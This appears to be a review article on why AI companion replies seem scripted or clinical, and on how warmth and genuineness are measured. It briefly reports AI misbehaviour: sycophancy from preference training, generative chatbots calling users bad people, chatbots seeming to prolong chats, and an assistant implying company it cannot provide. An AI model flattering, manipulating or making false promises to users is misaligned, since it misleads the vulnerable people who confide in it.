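# Scripted and Clinical Language in AI Companions: Perceived Genuineness, Warmth and Curiosity

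## What counts as scripted, clinical, warm and genuine

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The term covers products sold for that purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, and general assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people use in the same way. Users often complain that a reply was correct, even kind, but still read like a script or a therapy leaflet. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied why replies come across that way. Developers have tried to measure warmth and curiosity, the main qualities users miss, and to train chatbots to show them.

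In an invented example, a user types, "Bad day. My manager moved my presentation up to Friday without asking me, and I just sat there and nodded." One chatbot replies, "I'm sorry you're having a hard day! Would you like to try a breathing exercise?" Another replies, "It sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed, and those feelings are completely valid. Consider making time for self-care, and reach out to a trusted friend or a mental health professional." A third replies, "So you lost days of preparation and then had to look fine about it. What made you nod? Did it catch you off guard, or does it go badly for people who object?"

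The offer of a breathing exercise is a *scripted reply*. Someone at the company wrote it in advance, and the software sends it when a rule or a ranking system selects it, here perhaps because the message contains the words "bad day". The reply about valid feelings has a *clinical tone*, meaning that it sounds like a therapist, a crisis line or a safety notice. Clinical tone can be detached or over-soothing, and this example is a little of both. A language model may well have generated the reply, in which case it is not scripted in the strict sense. It still follows a *template*, a recurring order of moves, here restating, validating and then advising. Each identifiable supportive move is a *tactic*. The reply about nodding also uses tactics, a paraphrase and some questions, but it would not make sense as a reply to anyone else's bad day.

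"Scripted" describes how a reply was produced, and "clinical" describes how it sounds. Users see only the text, so when they call a chatbot scripted, they usually mean that it sounds scripted. Sometimes its replies actually are scripted too. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) quotes a user of a rule-based mental health app who found it "very scripted", "impersonal" and "frustratingly dumb".

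### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates of chatbot use depend heavily on what the pollster asks. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, about half used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Only 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

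Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a much larger figure, 27% of US adult internet users. It counts anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. To find such people, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet users in May 2026, and the final sample was 1,000 (Elon University, 2026). Only 20% of that group used AI when they felt lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship, so the two surveys' findings are closer than their headline figures. Within the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, so a change of tone in a general assistant probably reaches many more people seeking company than a change in a specialised app.

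Young people report more use of AI as a companion. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they used AI this way, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). In most countries, they were more likely to rate that companionship as medium than as high or low. Those who used AI as a companion also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led to that use.

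### How a language model produces a reply

A large language model is a program that computes probabilities for text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again until the reply is complete. If *c* is the conversation and *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply, then

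P(reply) = p(*t*₁ | *c*) × p(*t*₂ | *c*, *t*₁) × p(*t*₃ | *c*, *t*₁, *t*₂) × …

AI companions often repeat phrases such as "those feelings are completely valid" because they are probable after many different messages, not because someone wrote them beforehand.

Developers set these probabilities in stages. They first train the model on a vast body of text, adjusting its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including a hostile forum argument. *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on examples of the behaviour the developers want. These may be sample conversations, or pairs of replies with the better one marked. The marks can come from a human rater or an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to score or classify other texts against written criteria. Training then makes the preferred kind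 of reply more probable across all conversations. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the model can develop *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate.

A developer can also change an assistant's style without any training by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. In *Who Cares?*, Branch and Covaci built two assistants on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.2. They instructed one to be warm and acknowledge feelings before giving guidance, and the other to be "affect-neutral" and avoid emotional language. In one case, a user had a rejected application and an unclear notice. The warm assistant replied "I'm sorry you're dealing with that" and offered to help work through it, while the neutral one first asked for the text of the notice. Both gave much the same practical help. Branch and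 Covaci wrote the cases themselves and tested no users, so the comparison shows how easily a developer can change tone, but not how people respond to it.

### Genuineness between people

Psychotherapists were arguing about genuineness long before chatbots existed. In a 1957 paper, the American psychologist Carl Rogers set out the conditions he considered necessary and sufficient for therapy to work. Three of them concern the therapist's attitude. Empathy is an accurate sense of the client's experience. Unconditional positive regard is acceptance that does not depend on what the client says or does. Congruence is the "match or fit" between inner feelings and outer display, as a textbook chapter from A First Look puts it. A bored therapist who says "how fascinating" lacks congruence. For Rogers, congruence rules out indiscriminate self-disclosure as well as deception.

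Gregory Kolden and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis, which Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Congruence/genuineness* examines in detail, pooled 21 estimates of the link between therapist genuineness and outcome, covering 1,192 clients. The combined correlation was 0.23, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If genuineness caused the improvement, it would account for about 5% of the difference in outcomes between clients. Kolden, Klein and colleagues' *Congruence/Genuineness* (2011) had found a similar correlation of 0.24 from 16 studies.

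The best argument for a real effect is that only two of the 21 estimates were negative, and neither was statistically significant. But there were no randomised trials, and the causation could run the other way, since a therapist may find it easier to relax and be natural with a client who is doing well. The correlation also varied considerably, and was just 0.06 across four studies in outpatient mental health settings. Genuineness has also been studied less than empathy. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis of the working bond between therapist and client, drew on 45 studies that measured empathy and only 13 that measured genuineness.

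The (closest) evidence on scripted chatbots comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the helper draws out the client's own reasons to change and holds back warnings and uninvited advice. Drug and Alcohol Findings describes two American studies of the method. In one, researchers analysed recordings of addiction counsellors who had applied for training. After allowing for general social skill, they found that counsellors who broke the method's rules more often had clients who engaged better. The researchers thought these counsellors came across as genuine because they voiced the concern they actually felt. The link held only among counsellors who were already empathic and skilled, and the researchers proposed their explanation after seeing the result. In the other study, parole officers took a two-day workshop, and raters who listened to tapes of their sessions judged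 them less genuine afterwards. The officers said the new approach felt unnatural. This suggests that a sound method can make people seem false, at least while they are still uncomfortable using it.

### What a chatbot could be genuine about

Congruence is a match between inner experience and outward expression, and people dispute whether a chatbot has any inner experience. Maurich Novelli and colleagues describe two positions. One is that simulated empathy cannot be genuine, however authentic it looks, because there is no emotional experience behind it. The other, a pragmatic one, is to set that question aside and consider how people feel when they receive the reply and whether it meets their needs.

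Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, divide empathy into a cognitive part (working out how someone sees their situation), an affective part (sharing the feeling) and a motivational part (wanting to help). They think AI already manages the cognitive part to some degree and may never manage the affective part, while its claim to the motivational part is open to dispute. They are responding to the psychologist Anat Perry, who argued in 2023 that learning that a machine wrote a message destroys any sense that somebody shares one's pain. Tagesson and Stenseke answer that the recipient's attitude cannot settle the value of empathy. A parent's empathy, for example, is worth something even if the child doubts it. That seems right, but it does not show that a chatbot feels anything, and they do not claim that it does.

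They also suggest that present systems seem false because these systems display the same concern to anyone who asks, whereas human empathy is selective. They expect an algorithm tuned to one person to seem more genuine. Their main support for this prediction is that some people already have strong feelings for their AI companions.

Some kinds of falseness can be checked without settling the dispute about inner states. In one of Branch and Covaci's cases, the warm assistant tells a user in crisis, "I can stay with you in this conversation". They object that this implies a promise of company that the system cannot keep beyond the session.

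For the other terms, researchers measure what people perceive, using questionnaires and sometimes counts of features in the text. *Perceived genuineness*, which many studies call perceived authenticity, is a person's judgement that expressed care is sincere and not a performance. *Perceived empathy* is a rater's or user's judgement that a reply shows understanding and concern. *Feeling heard* is the recipient's own sense of having been understood and taken seriously, which an outside rater cannot have for them. Research on human therapists also relies on perception, since most of the studies that Kolden and colleagues pooled asked clients how genuine the therapist seemed.

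People can perceive one of these qualities in an AI without perceiving the others. In the survey by Elon University, 55% of AI companion users agreed that AI validates their feelings, 43% that it understands them as a person, and 36% that it cares about their well-being. So a fair number of users felt validated by AI without agreeing that it cares about them.

### Warmth, competence and curiosity

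The social psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues have argued that people judge one another mainly on warmth (whether the other person means well) and competence (whether that person can act on the intention). For chatbots, *warmth* is the degree to which an agent's words lead people to infer friendly intent towards them, whether or not any exists. The app user who found the replies "impersonal" and "frustratingly dumb" was complaining about both warmth and competence. A friendlier script would have addressed only the first complaint, and might even have made things worse. Branch and Covaci cite an experiment with a vaccination chatbot in which supportive phrasing lowered users' sense of autonomy when the chatbot more often failed to answer their questions.

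A standard account of curiosity comes from the economist George Loewenstein, who in 1994 described it as the discomfort of noticing a gap between what one knows and what one wants to know. A person must therefore know something about a subject to be curious about it, because otherwise they cannot see what is missing. "What made you nod?" is about a specific gap in the story the user has just told, while "Would you like to tell me more?" fits any story and may mainly prolong the chat. Some users notice this; 27% of Elon's respondents said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking.

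Asking whether a chatbot can *wish* to close a gap in its knowledge raises the same problem as congruence, so researchers instead classify the questions it asks. A *curiosity-oriented question* asks for reasons, assumptions, perspectives or alternatives. "What time is the presentation?" does not qualify because it asks only for a detail of the task.

### Three reasons a reply can feel false

A reply may seem scripted or clinical because of its wording. "Those feelings are completely valid" would annoy many people even if a friend said it over a drink. An experimenter can test for this by varying the text and keeping everything else the same, including what readers believe about its author.

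The problem may instead be the source. Someone can like a reply until they learn that a machine wrote it, even though the words haven't changed. Researchers study this by varying the *source label*, which is what they tell people about whether a human or an AI wrote a message.

A chatbot may also seem hollow to long-time users because an update has changed how it answers, even if a newcomer would find it pleasant. Users get to know their chatbot's habits, and many help to shape them. In Elon's survey, 28% had given their chatbot instructions for how to treat them, and 19% had given it a name. A half-hour experiment with new users cannot reproduce the effect of an update, because they have nothing to compare the chatbot with.

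In daily use, the causes occur together. Someone who complains that a chatbot "talks like a therapist now" is objecting to both the wording and the change, and the stiff phrasing may also have reminded them that a machine wrote it.

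## How a chatbot's replies come to follow a template

Scripted chatbots repeat themselves because they have a limited stock of sentences. Language models have no such stock, yet their supportive replies follow a template so regular that researchers have written it down as a formula. To fix the repetition, a scripted chatbot needs more or better sentences, while a language model needs different instructions or training.

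### Replies that people wrote in advance

ELIZA, an early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT, ran on keywords and stock phrases. Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966) that each keyword had decomposition rules, which cut the user's sentence into parts, and reassembly rules, which built a reply from those parts. For example, the decomposition rule (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then replaces the 3 with the third part, giving "What makes you think I hate you". It would insert any other words in that position, whether or not the result made sense.

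When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a remark that would suit any conversation, or returned to something the user had typed earlier. When it did find one, it deleted everything after the next comma or full stop. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, ELIZA turned "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" into "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". It would probably have answered the message about the rescheduled presentation with "Your manager moved your presentation up to Friday without asking you". ELIZA would have deleted the part about nodding because it comes after the comma.

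The only serious scripts at the time made ELIZA answer roughly like a therapist of Carl Rogers's school. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can plausibly act as if they know almost nothing about the world, so therapeutic language in chatbots began partly as a way to hide a program's lack of knowledge. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient, and that it preserves their sense of "being heard and understood".

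Woebot, a mental health chatbot, replied in whole, prewritten sentences. According to its maker, Woebot Health, staff writers composed every line and clinicians reviewed it. Conversations followed a very large decision tree. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, processed each user message, and the category determined which branch of prewritten lines came next. The company preferred this design because generative models can invent facts, and some had called users bad people. Even when it later used language models to do the sorting, Woebot Health still routed users to human-written content.

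Such trees are safe but brittle. Stanford AI Lab, whose researchers combined scripted and generated dialogue in a chatbot called Chirpy Cardinal, reports that they typically fail when a user says something the writers did not foresee. The classifier picks the wrong branch, and the conversation is hard to recover. For example, a chatbot that classified "I just sat there and nodded" as tiredness might offer sleep advice to someone who had never mentioned sleep. Even if the advice were well written and clinically sound, it would seem to ignore the user's message.

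Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said in a 2023 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, that when the app launched in 2017, about 90% of it was scripts, retrieval models and datasets, and 10% was generative AI "that could do very little". A retrieval model picks its replies from a large collection of existing conversations. According to teaching slides by ÚFAL (2025), a linguistics institute at Charles University in Prague, it first makes a quick, rough search for stored messages that resemble the user's, then ranks the replies to those messages more carefully. It can only use sentences already in the collection, and its replies are often inconsistent because many different people wrote them. For example, a companion might mention a sister one day and say it is an only child the next.

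Replika's generative part included CakeChat, a neural network that was trained on human text conversations and could generate replies that conveyed a chosen emotion. Artem Rodichev, then head of AI at Replika's maker, Luka, said in RE-WORK's *Would you call Siri your friend?* that the main obstacle was a shortage of good conversations between friends to train on. According to Kuyda, generative models made up 90% of the product by 2023.

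Even crude software of this kind could move people. Before Replika, Kuyda's team took a simple banking chatbot around small towns in Russia, where a woman who worked in a glass factory cried and said no one talked to her that way.

### Ten things a supportive reply can do

Researchers have to infer a language model's template from its replies, because it isn't written in a file they can read. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for regularities by labelling what each phrase does for the reader. They began with categories from earlier research on empathy and social support, which three raters refined while coding real replies. The result was ten tactics, seven of which appear as letters in the template they found.

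| Tactic | What the writer does | Example | Letter in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | States their own reaction | "I'm so sorry" | X |
| Validation | Affirms or normalises the person's feelings | "That makes sense" | V |
| Paraphrasing | Restates the person's situation or feelings | "It sounds like you and your roommate are having conflict" | P |
| Empowerment | Praises the person's strength or ability | "You've got this" | E |
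| Reappraisal | Offers a different way to see the situation | "It wasn't your fault" | R |
| Advice | Suggests something to do | "Talk to your boss" | A |
| Information | Gives facts or resources | "Migraines can be caused by stress" | I |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a personal experience | "That happened to me too" | None |
| Assistance | Offers to help personally | "I can look into this for you" | None |
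| Questioning | Asks about feelings or events | "What happened?" | None |

In Study 1, the researchers collected 101 Reddit posts about relationships, family and friends, work or school, travel and mental health. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies, and GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 wrote 303, 101 each. Human raters marked the tactics phrase by phrase, counting several pieces of advice in a row as one instance. The raters agreed well on a shared sample of 100 replies (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and one rater coded the rest.

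A separate group of 500 people rated the replies for empathy from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' replies averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. Each rater read only four to eight replies, so few would have noticed a recurring pattern. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect that people will notice it only after several interactions.

People and models both used a little over five different tactics per reply, but the models nearly always used the same ones. Paraphrasing, validation and advice each appeared in at least 89% of every model's replies. Questions appeared in 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 10.9% of Llama's and 0.9% of Qwen's. The models never disclosed a personal experience, whereas 17.2% of the human replies did. A chatbot would have to invent such an experience, so leaving it out is easier to defend than asking so few questions.

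In Study 2, which was larger, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 wrote 2,962 replies to 1,000 Reddit posts. The human replies were the top-voted comments on the same posts, provided they had at least 100 words. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the tactics. The newer models gave advice in 55% to 81% of replies, less often than their predecessors, but still paraphrased and validated in almost every reply. The Redditors' comments were very different from the psychology graduates' replies, and 68.2% of them included something about the commenter.

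### Matching a reply to the formula

To describe the order of tactics, Gueorguieva and colleagues turned each reply into a string of letters and used regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. Their shortest pattern describes how a typical model reply begins:

`^X?[PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+`

Here is an invented reply to the user with the rescheduled presentation: "I'm so sorry. Anyone would be upset. Your manager moved your presentation without asking, and you had to sit there and nod. You could ask for a few more days. Managers often forget how long a talk takes to prepare. You've got this." Its sentences use, in order, emotional expression, validation, paraphrasing, advice, information and empowerment, so its string is XVPAIE.

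- `^` means that the match must begin at the start of the reply.
- `X?` allows one emotional expression or none. Here it matches "I'm so sorry".
- `[PV]+` requires one or more tactics from the set in brackets, in any order. It matches the validation and the paraphrase.
- `[XE]?` allows one emotional expression or statement of empowerment. There is none at this point, so the search moves on.
- `[AIP]+` requires at least one piece of advice, information or paraphrasing. It matches the advice and the information.

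The pattern covers five of the reply's six tactics, or 83%, leaving out only the final E. The curious reply about nodding doesn't match because it follows its paraphrase with questions, and the pattern requires something other than a question there. A comment that opens with "Same thing happened to me" doesn't match even at the first letter.

The researchers extended this opening in four steps. Pattern 2 adds `[VXER]+`, a stretch of validation, emotional expression, empowerment or reappraisal, which would cover the leftover "You've got this". Patterns 3 to 5 add another `[AIP]+`, another `[VXER]+` and a last `[AIP]+`. A reply that ends early still fits the full template if one of the shorter patterns covers all of it. In plain terms, the model restates and validates, then alternates between practical help and reassurance.

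Two percentages describe how well the pattern fits the replies. Coverage across replies is the share of all replies that match the pattern. Coverage within replies is the share of tactics in a matching reply that the pattern accounts for, averaged over all matching replies.

| Writer | Opening pattern, across | Opening pattern, within | Full template, across | Full template, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
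| Study 1: psychology graduates | 61.0% | 46.7% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| Study 1: GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 50.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Study 1: Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 58.3% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Study 1: Qwen 2.5 | 91.1% | 60.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Study 2: Redditors | 11.7% | 44.8% | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| Study 2: GPT-4o | 71.9% | 49.8% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Study 2: Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 55.1% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Study 2: Qwen3 | 61.9% | 35.6% | 59.9% | 81.1% |

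The researchers developed the patterns using Study 1. The patterns also fitted most model replies in Study 2, which is more impressive because that study had new posts and newer models.

### Weak points in the comparison

The formula is loose: because P belongs to both `[PV]` and `[AIP]`, validation followed by a paraphrase is enough to match the opening pattern. The labelling rules in Study 2 split "It's understandable that you're feeling overwhelmed" into exactly those two tactics, so a reply could match because of one sentence. Only 54.6% of Llama 3.3's replies contained advice and 19.6% contained information, so at most 74.2% contained either, yet 87.9% matched. At least 13.7% of its replies therefore matched without any advice or information. "Restate, validate, advise" describes a typical model reply, but not every match. The looseness cannot explain the gap between models and people,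 because the researchers applied the same rule to the Redditors and few of their replies matched.

The gap depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. The template fitted 40% of the psychology graduates' replies and 6% of the Redditors' comments. Some graduates may have learned the same sequence in their psychology training, and a few may have used AI, which the researchers did little to prevent. Redditors like to tell their own stories, which the template doesn't include. They may well have a template of their own, such as describing a similar experience and then giving blunt advice, but one built around model replies would not detect it.

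The human and model replies were also pooled unevenly. A hundred replies from one model are rather like a hundred replies from one person, and any single writer has habits, whereas the human replies came from 27 people in Study 1 and a large online crowd in Study 2. However, three families of models from different companies shared most of their habits, which makes the imbalance a less serious objection than it would be if each model had its own.

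The instructions differed too. The researchers asked the graduates to write as a close friend, at any length, but told the models to act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words. That limit might encourage a compact, all-purpose answer, but it probably mattered little for GPT-4 Turbo, whose replies averaged 234 words, the same as the graduates' replies.

Claude's labels scored an average of 0.70 against the human labels from Study 1, on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The score for validation was only 0.59. Some of these errors are harmless because validation and paraphrasing are usually interchangeable in the formula at the start of a reply.

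### Longer conversations and newer models

Every reply in both studies answered a single post, and a person writing one reply to a stranger has less reason to ask a question than someone in the middle of a chat. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 322 real emotional-support conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. These models asked questions in 25% to 34% of their turns, against 42% for human supporters in a separate set of 50 conversations. So the task partly explains why there were almost no questions in Study 1. In these multi-turn conversations, the models still gave advice in 64% to 89% of their turns.

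Zhan and colleagues also measured "stickiness", the probability that a tactic in one turn appears again in the next. It was between 0.50 and 0.56 for the models and 0.27 for people. Part of this difference arises because the models used more tactics per turn. If every turn contained a random two of the ten tactics, a given tactic would recur 20% of the time, and with four or five per turn, 40% to 50% of the time. The human turns averaged 21 words and two tactics. A small Qwen model that the researchers merely told to be empathic averaged 70 words and 4.5 tactics, and its stickiness was 0.51, not far above chance. The number of tactics doesn't explain all of the repetition, however. In the conversations with GPT and Llama, a tactic was much more likely to appear if it had been in the previous turn, whereas for people the previous turn made little difference.

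*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on a 2026 model. It used AI judges to look for nine behaviours in 8,930 replies by GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts. The three soothing behaviours (validating feelings, calming distress and affirming the person's worth) each appeared in 80% to 93% of replies. Three that reframe the situation, for example by explaining the reaction or offering another interpretation, each appeared in 68% to 85%. The content of supportive replies was still very uniform, but the study did not record the order in which the behaviours appeared, so its data cannot show whether the replies still followed the template.

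They did find that a short instruction was enough to shift the mix. Telling the chatbot to reply as a licensed therapist produced more reframing and less agreement with the user's version of events, while telling it to reply as a close friend had the opposite effect. Both instructions produced more soothing than no instruction.

Other recent work also finds replies heavy with advice. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, models suggested 5.6 coping strategies per reply and human supporters suggested 1.3. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) used simulated help-seekers and reached the conclusion in its title. But the models differed a lot in skill. On a 36-point scale of crisis support, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 31.1, GPT-4.1 22.9 and Mistral Medium 19.6. These scores came from an AI judge and only seven simulated people, but they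 are a reason not to assume that all models are equally formulaic.

### Why models settle on the same moves

Training on human preferences is the explanation with the most evidence behind it. Suppose that 55% of raters prefer reply A, which validates first, to reply B, which opens with a question. Developers commonly train a reward model, a program that predicts such choices, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from it, with a penalty for straying from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal outcome of this training is

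odds of A over B after training = odds before training × (0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β)

If the chatbot originally wrote A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so a slight preference among raters leads it to write A 88% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the general result and gives the example of two synonyms. Even if a person has no strong preference between them, the ideally trained model would use one of them nearly all the time.

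Raters seem to favour validation, at least slightly. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets and found significantly more emotional validation in the preferred ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a weaker, less consistent effect in three collections of preference data. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Raters also tend to favour typical text, according to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026). Even when answers are equally correct, they tend to prefer text to which a model not yet trained for chat assigns a high probability.

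These findings could explain why models validate so much, but they don't do much to explain why validation comes before advice. In an experiment that bears more directly on repetition, Zhan and colleagues trained two small Qwen models on a reward that reflected preferences about counselling replies. Stickiness rose from 0.51 to 0.65 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.67 in the other. But the replies also grew from roughly 70 words to 200 and used about two more tactics each, which would raise stickiness by chance. The reward may have mainly taught the models to use more tactics in each reply, rather than to repeat themselves. When the researchers added a reward for departing from the previous turn's tactics, the larger model's stickiness fell to 0.42, so the repetition is not inherent in language models.

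Shared training data would explain why models from different companies resemble one another. The tactics that a model family used in Study 1 correlated at 0.85 to 0.89 with those its successor used in Study 2. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence of similar uniformity across many model families and sizes. It also cites evidence that rare patterns gradually disappear when models train repeatedly on model-generated text, which could spread this uniformity. That loss of rare patterns could plausibly include unusual ways to comfort someone, but the evidence does not show that the supportive template arose this way. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that ordinary fine-tuning can either increase or reduce a model's variety, bringing it closer to that of its examples.

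The idea that models copied the sequence from therapy-style examples has the least direct support. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models' advice on 11,565 posts with the highest-scoring community replies. The models used therapeutic words such as "boundaries" and "healing" more often on every topic, including those that had little to do with mental health. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, the models' use of tactics correlated at 0.94 or more with the psychology graduates', while the graduates' correlated at only 0.37 with the Redditors'. Both results fit the idea, but raters' preference for a therapeutic tone could explain them equally well. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with counselling dialogues and one without, and compare the order of moves in their replies.

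## How warmth and perceived genuineness are measured

Counting tactics shows how repetitive a chatbot's replies are, but not whether people find them cold or false. Researchers measure those impressions by giving people questionnaires, computing scores from the words in a reply, or having a person or a language model judge the text against written criteria. These methods measure different things and often give conflicting results, so a claim that one chatbot is warmer than another is hard to interpret without knowing how warmth was measured.

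### Questionnaires

The shortest questionnaires measure Fiske's two dimensions, warmth and competence, with a few statements. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a chatbot "was warm", "was good-natured", "was competent" and "was capable". Such items take seconds to answer and work well for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but they don't show why someone chose a particular rating.

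Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) developed a longer questionnaire, the *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*. They asked 30 experts for ideas, selected items with the help of 324 people and tested the result on another 396, using 22 scenarios with more and less empathic systems. PETS has ten statements in two groups. Cox and colleagues had users rate each statement on a slider from 0 to 100.

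- **Emotional responsiveness** (six items): the chatbot "considered my mental state", "seemed emotionally intelligent", "expressed emotions", "sympathized with me", "showed interest in me" and "supported me in coping with an emotional situation".
- **Understanding and trust** (four items): the chatbot "understood my goals", "understood my needs" and "understood my intentions", and "I trusted the chatbot".

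The total is a weighted sum. The results Cox and colleagues report fit weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which would make the total a plain average of the ten ratings.

In their experiment, 234 people each described a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them, and GPT-4o replied with a suggestion. GPT-4o received the same instructions for writing the suggestion in every group. For five seconds before the suggestion appeared, one group saw a "thinking" note about the chatbot's wish to be empathetic, another saw a note about its reliance on expert knowledge, and a control group saw no note.

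| Note before the suggestion | Emotional responsiveness | Understanding and trust | PETS total | Warmth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 49.1 | 65.4 | 55.6 | 4.7 |
| Expertise | 39.2 | 71.6 | 52.2 | 4.2 |
| None | 35.2 | 61.7 | 45.8 | 4.0 |

The expertise note raised the total PETS score most of the way to that of the empathy note, mainly because people trusted the chatbot more. The expertise group did not differ significantly from the control group on emotional responsiveness. The two parts of PETS, taken separately, are therefore a better guide than the total to whether a chatbot seemed caring. The item "expressed emotions" is also doubtful for a chatbot, since a user could give a system a lower score for being candid about having no emotions.

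PETS has no item about sincerity. One participant who saw the empathy note complained that the chatbot had tried to express sympathy "but it felt fake". That person might well have agreed that the chatbot "sympathized with me", in which case the score would not have reflected the complaint.

Perceived genuineness needs its own questionnaire items, such as "The chatbot's concern seemed sincere" (an invented example). Kim, Kim and Chung (2026), in *Does AI-Driven Empathy Work in Healthcare Marketing?*, measured perceived authenticity separately for a health chatbot. They found that affective empathy, which involves sharing a feeling, lowered perceived authenticity, and that this reduced users' satisfaction and their sense that the chatbot understood them. A researcher who measured only empathy would miss that more empathic wording can make a chatbot seem less genuine.

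Asking users whether a chatbot is "authentic" is ambiguous, because the word can mean that its concern seems sincere or that it is honest about being a machine. In *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025), people chose between pairs of chatbot replies, and one participant wrote, "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry". This person might find a flat "I am an AI and do not have feelings" authentic but not at all caring.

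Scales for feeling heard and for perceived partner responsiveness come from research on human relationships. The psychologist Harry Reis and his colleagues define perceived partner responsiveness as a person's belief that their partner understands, values and cares about them. Respondents typically rate whether their partner really listens, or seems interested in what they are thinking and feeling. These scales are closer than PETS to measuring what people who confide in chatbots say they miss. But many of the items require a shared history. "Knows me well" is a reasonable item for a spouse, and perhaps for a Replika someone has used for two years, but it makes little sense after a single reply from a stranger or a chatbot.

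### Scores computed from the words

Scores computed from text alone are faster and less expensive to obtain than questionnaire ratings, which require people. The program Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) counts words in psychological categories and combines some of the counts into summary scores, including one called Authenticity. In *Empathy on Demand*, language models' replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment averaged 46 on this score, compared with 36 for replies from mental health professionals and 29 for those from untrained people. Because the score depends only on word choice and not on readers' opinions, these results don't show that the models were more genuine than the professionals, or even seemed so.

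Cheng and colleagues' SocioT Warmth uses a language model in place of word counts. The idea is that warm text should be more probable as something a friend said than as something a stranger said. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, computes the probability of the text with each of eight openings in front of it. The warm openings are "The friend said", "The lover said", "The mentor said" and "The idol said". The cold ones are "The stranger said", "The enemy said", "The examiner said" and "The dictator said". Cheng and colleagues paired them to keep topic and genre similar, so that "idol", for example, goes with "dictator". ("My friend said" belongs to a separate measure of social closeness in the same paper.) For a text *s*, the score is

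T(*s*) = log [ P₊(*s*) / P₋(*s*) ]

where P₊(*s*) is the sum, over the four warm openings *w*, of the probability of *w* followed by *s*, and P₋(*s*) is the same sum for the cold openings. Cheng and colleagues average each probability over 100 runs and use only the first 300 characters of *s*. A score above zero counts as warm.

Suppose *s* is "So you lost days of preparation and then had to look fine about it." The log-likelihoods below are invented. Because the probabilities are tiny, the table also gives each as a multiple of the largest, which does not change the ratio.

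| Warm opening | Log-likelihood | Relative probability | Cold opening | Log-likelihood | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friend | −60.0 | 1.00 | stranger | −60.4 | 0.67 |
| lover | −61.0 | 0.37 | enemy | −61.2 | 0.30 |
| mentor | −60.5 | 0.61 | examiner | −62.0 | 0.14 |
| idol | −62.1 | 0.12 | dictator | −62.5 | 0.08 |
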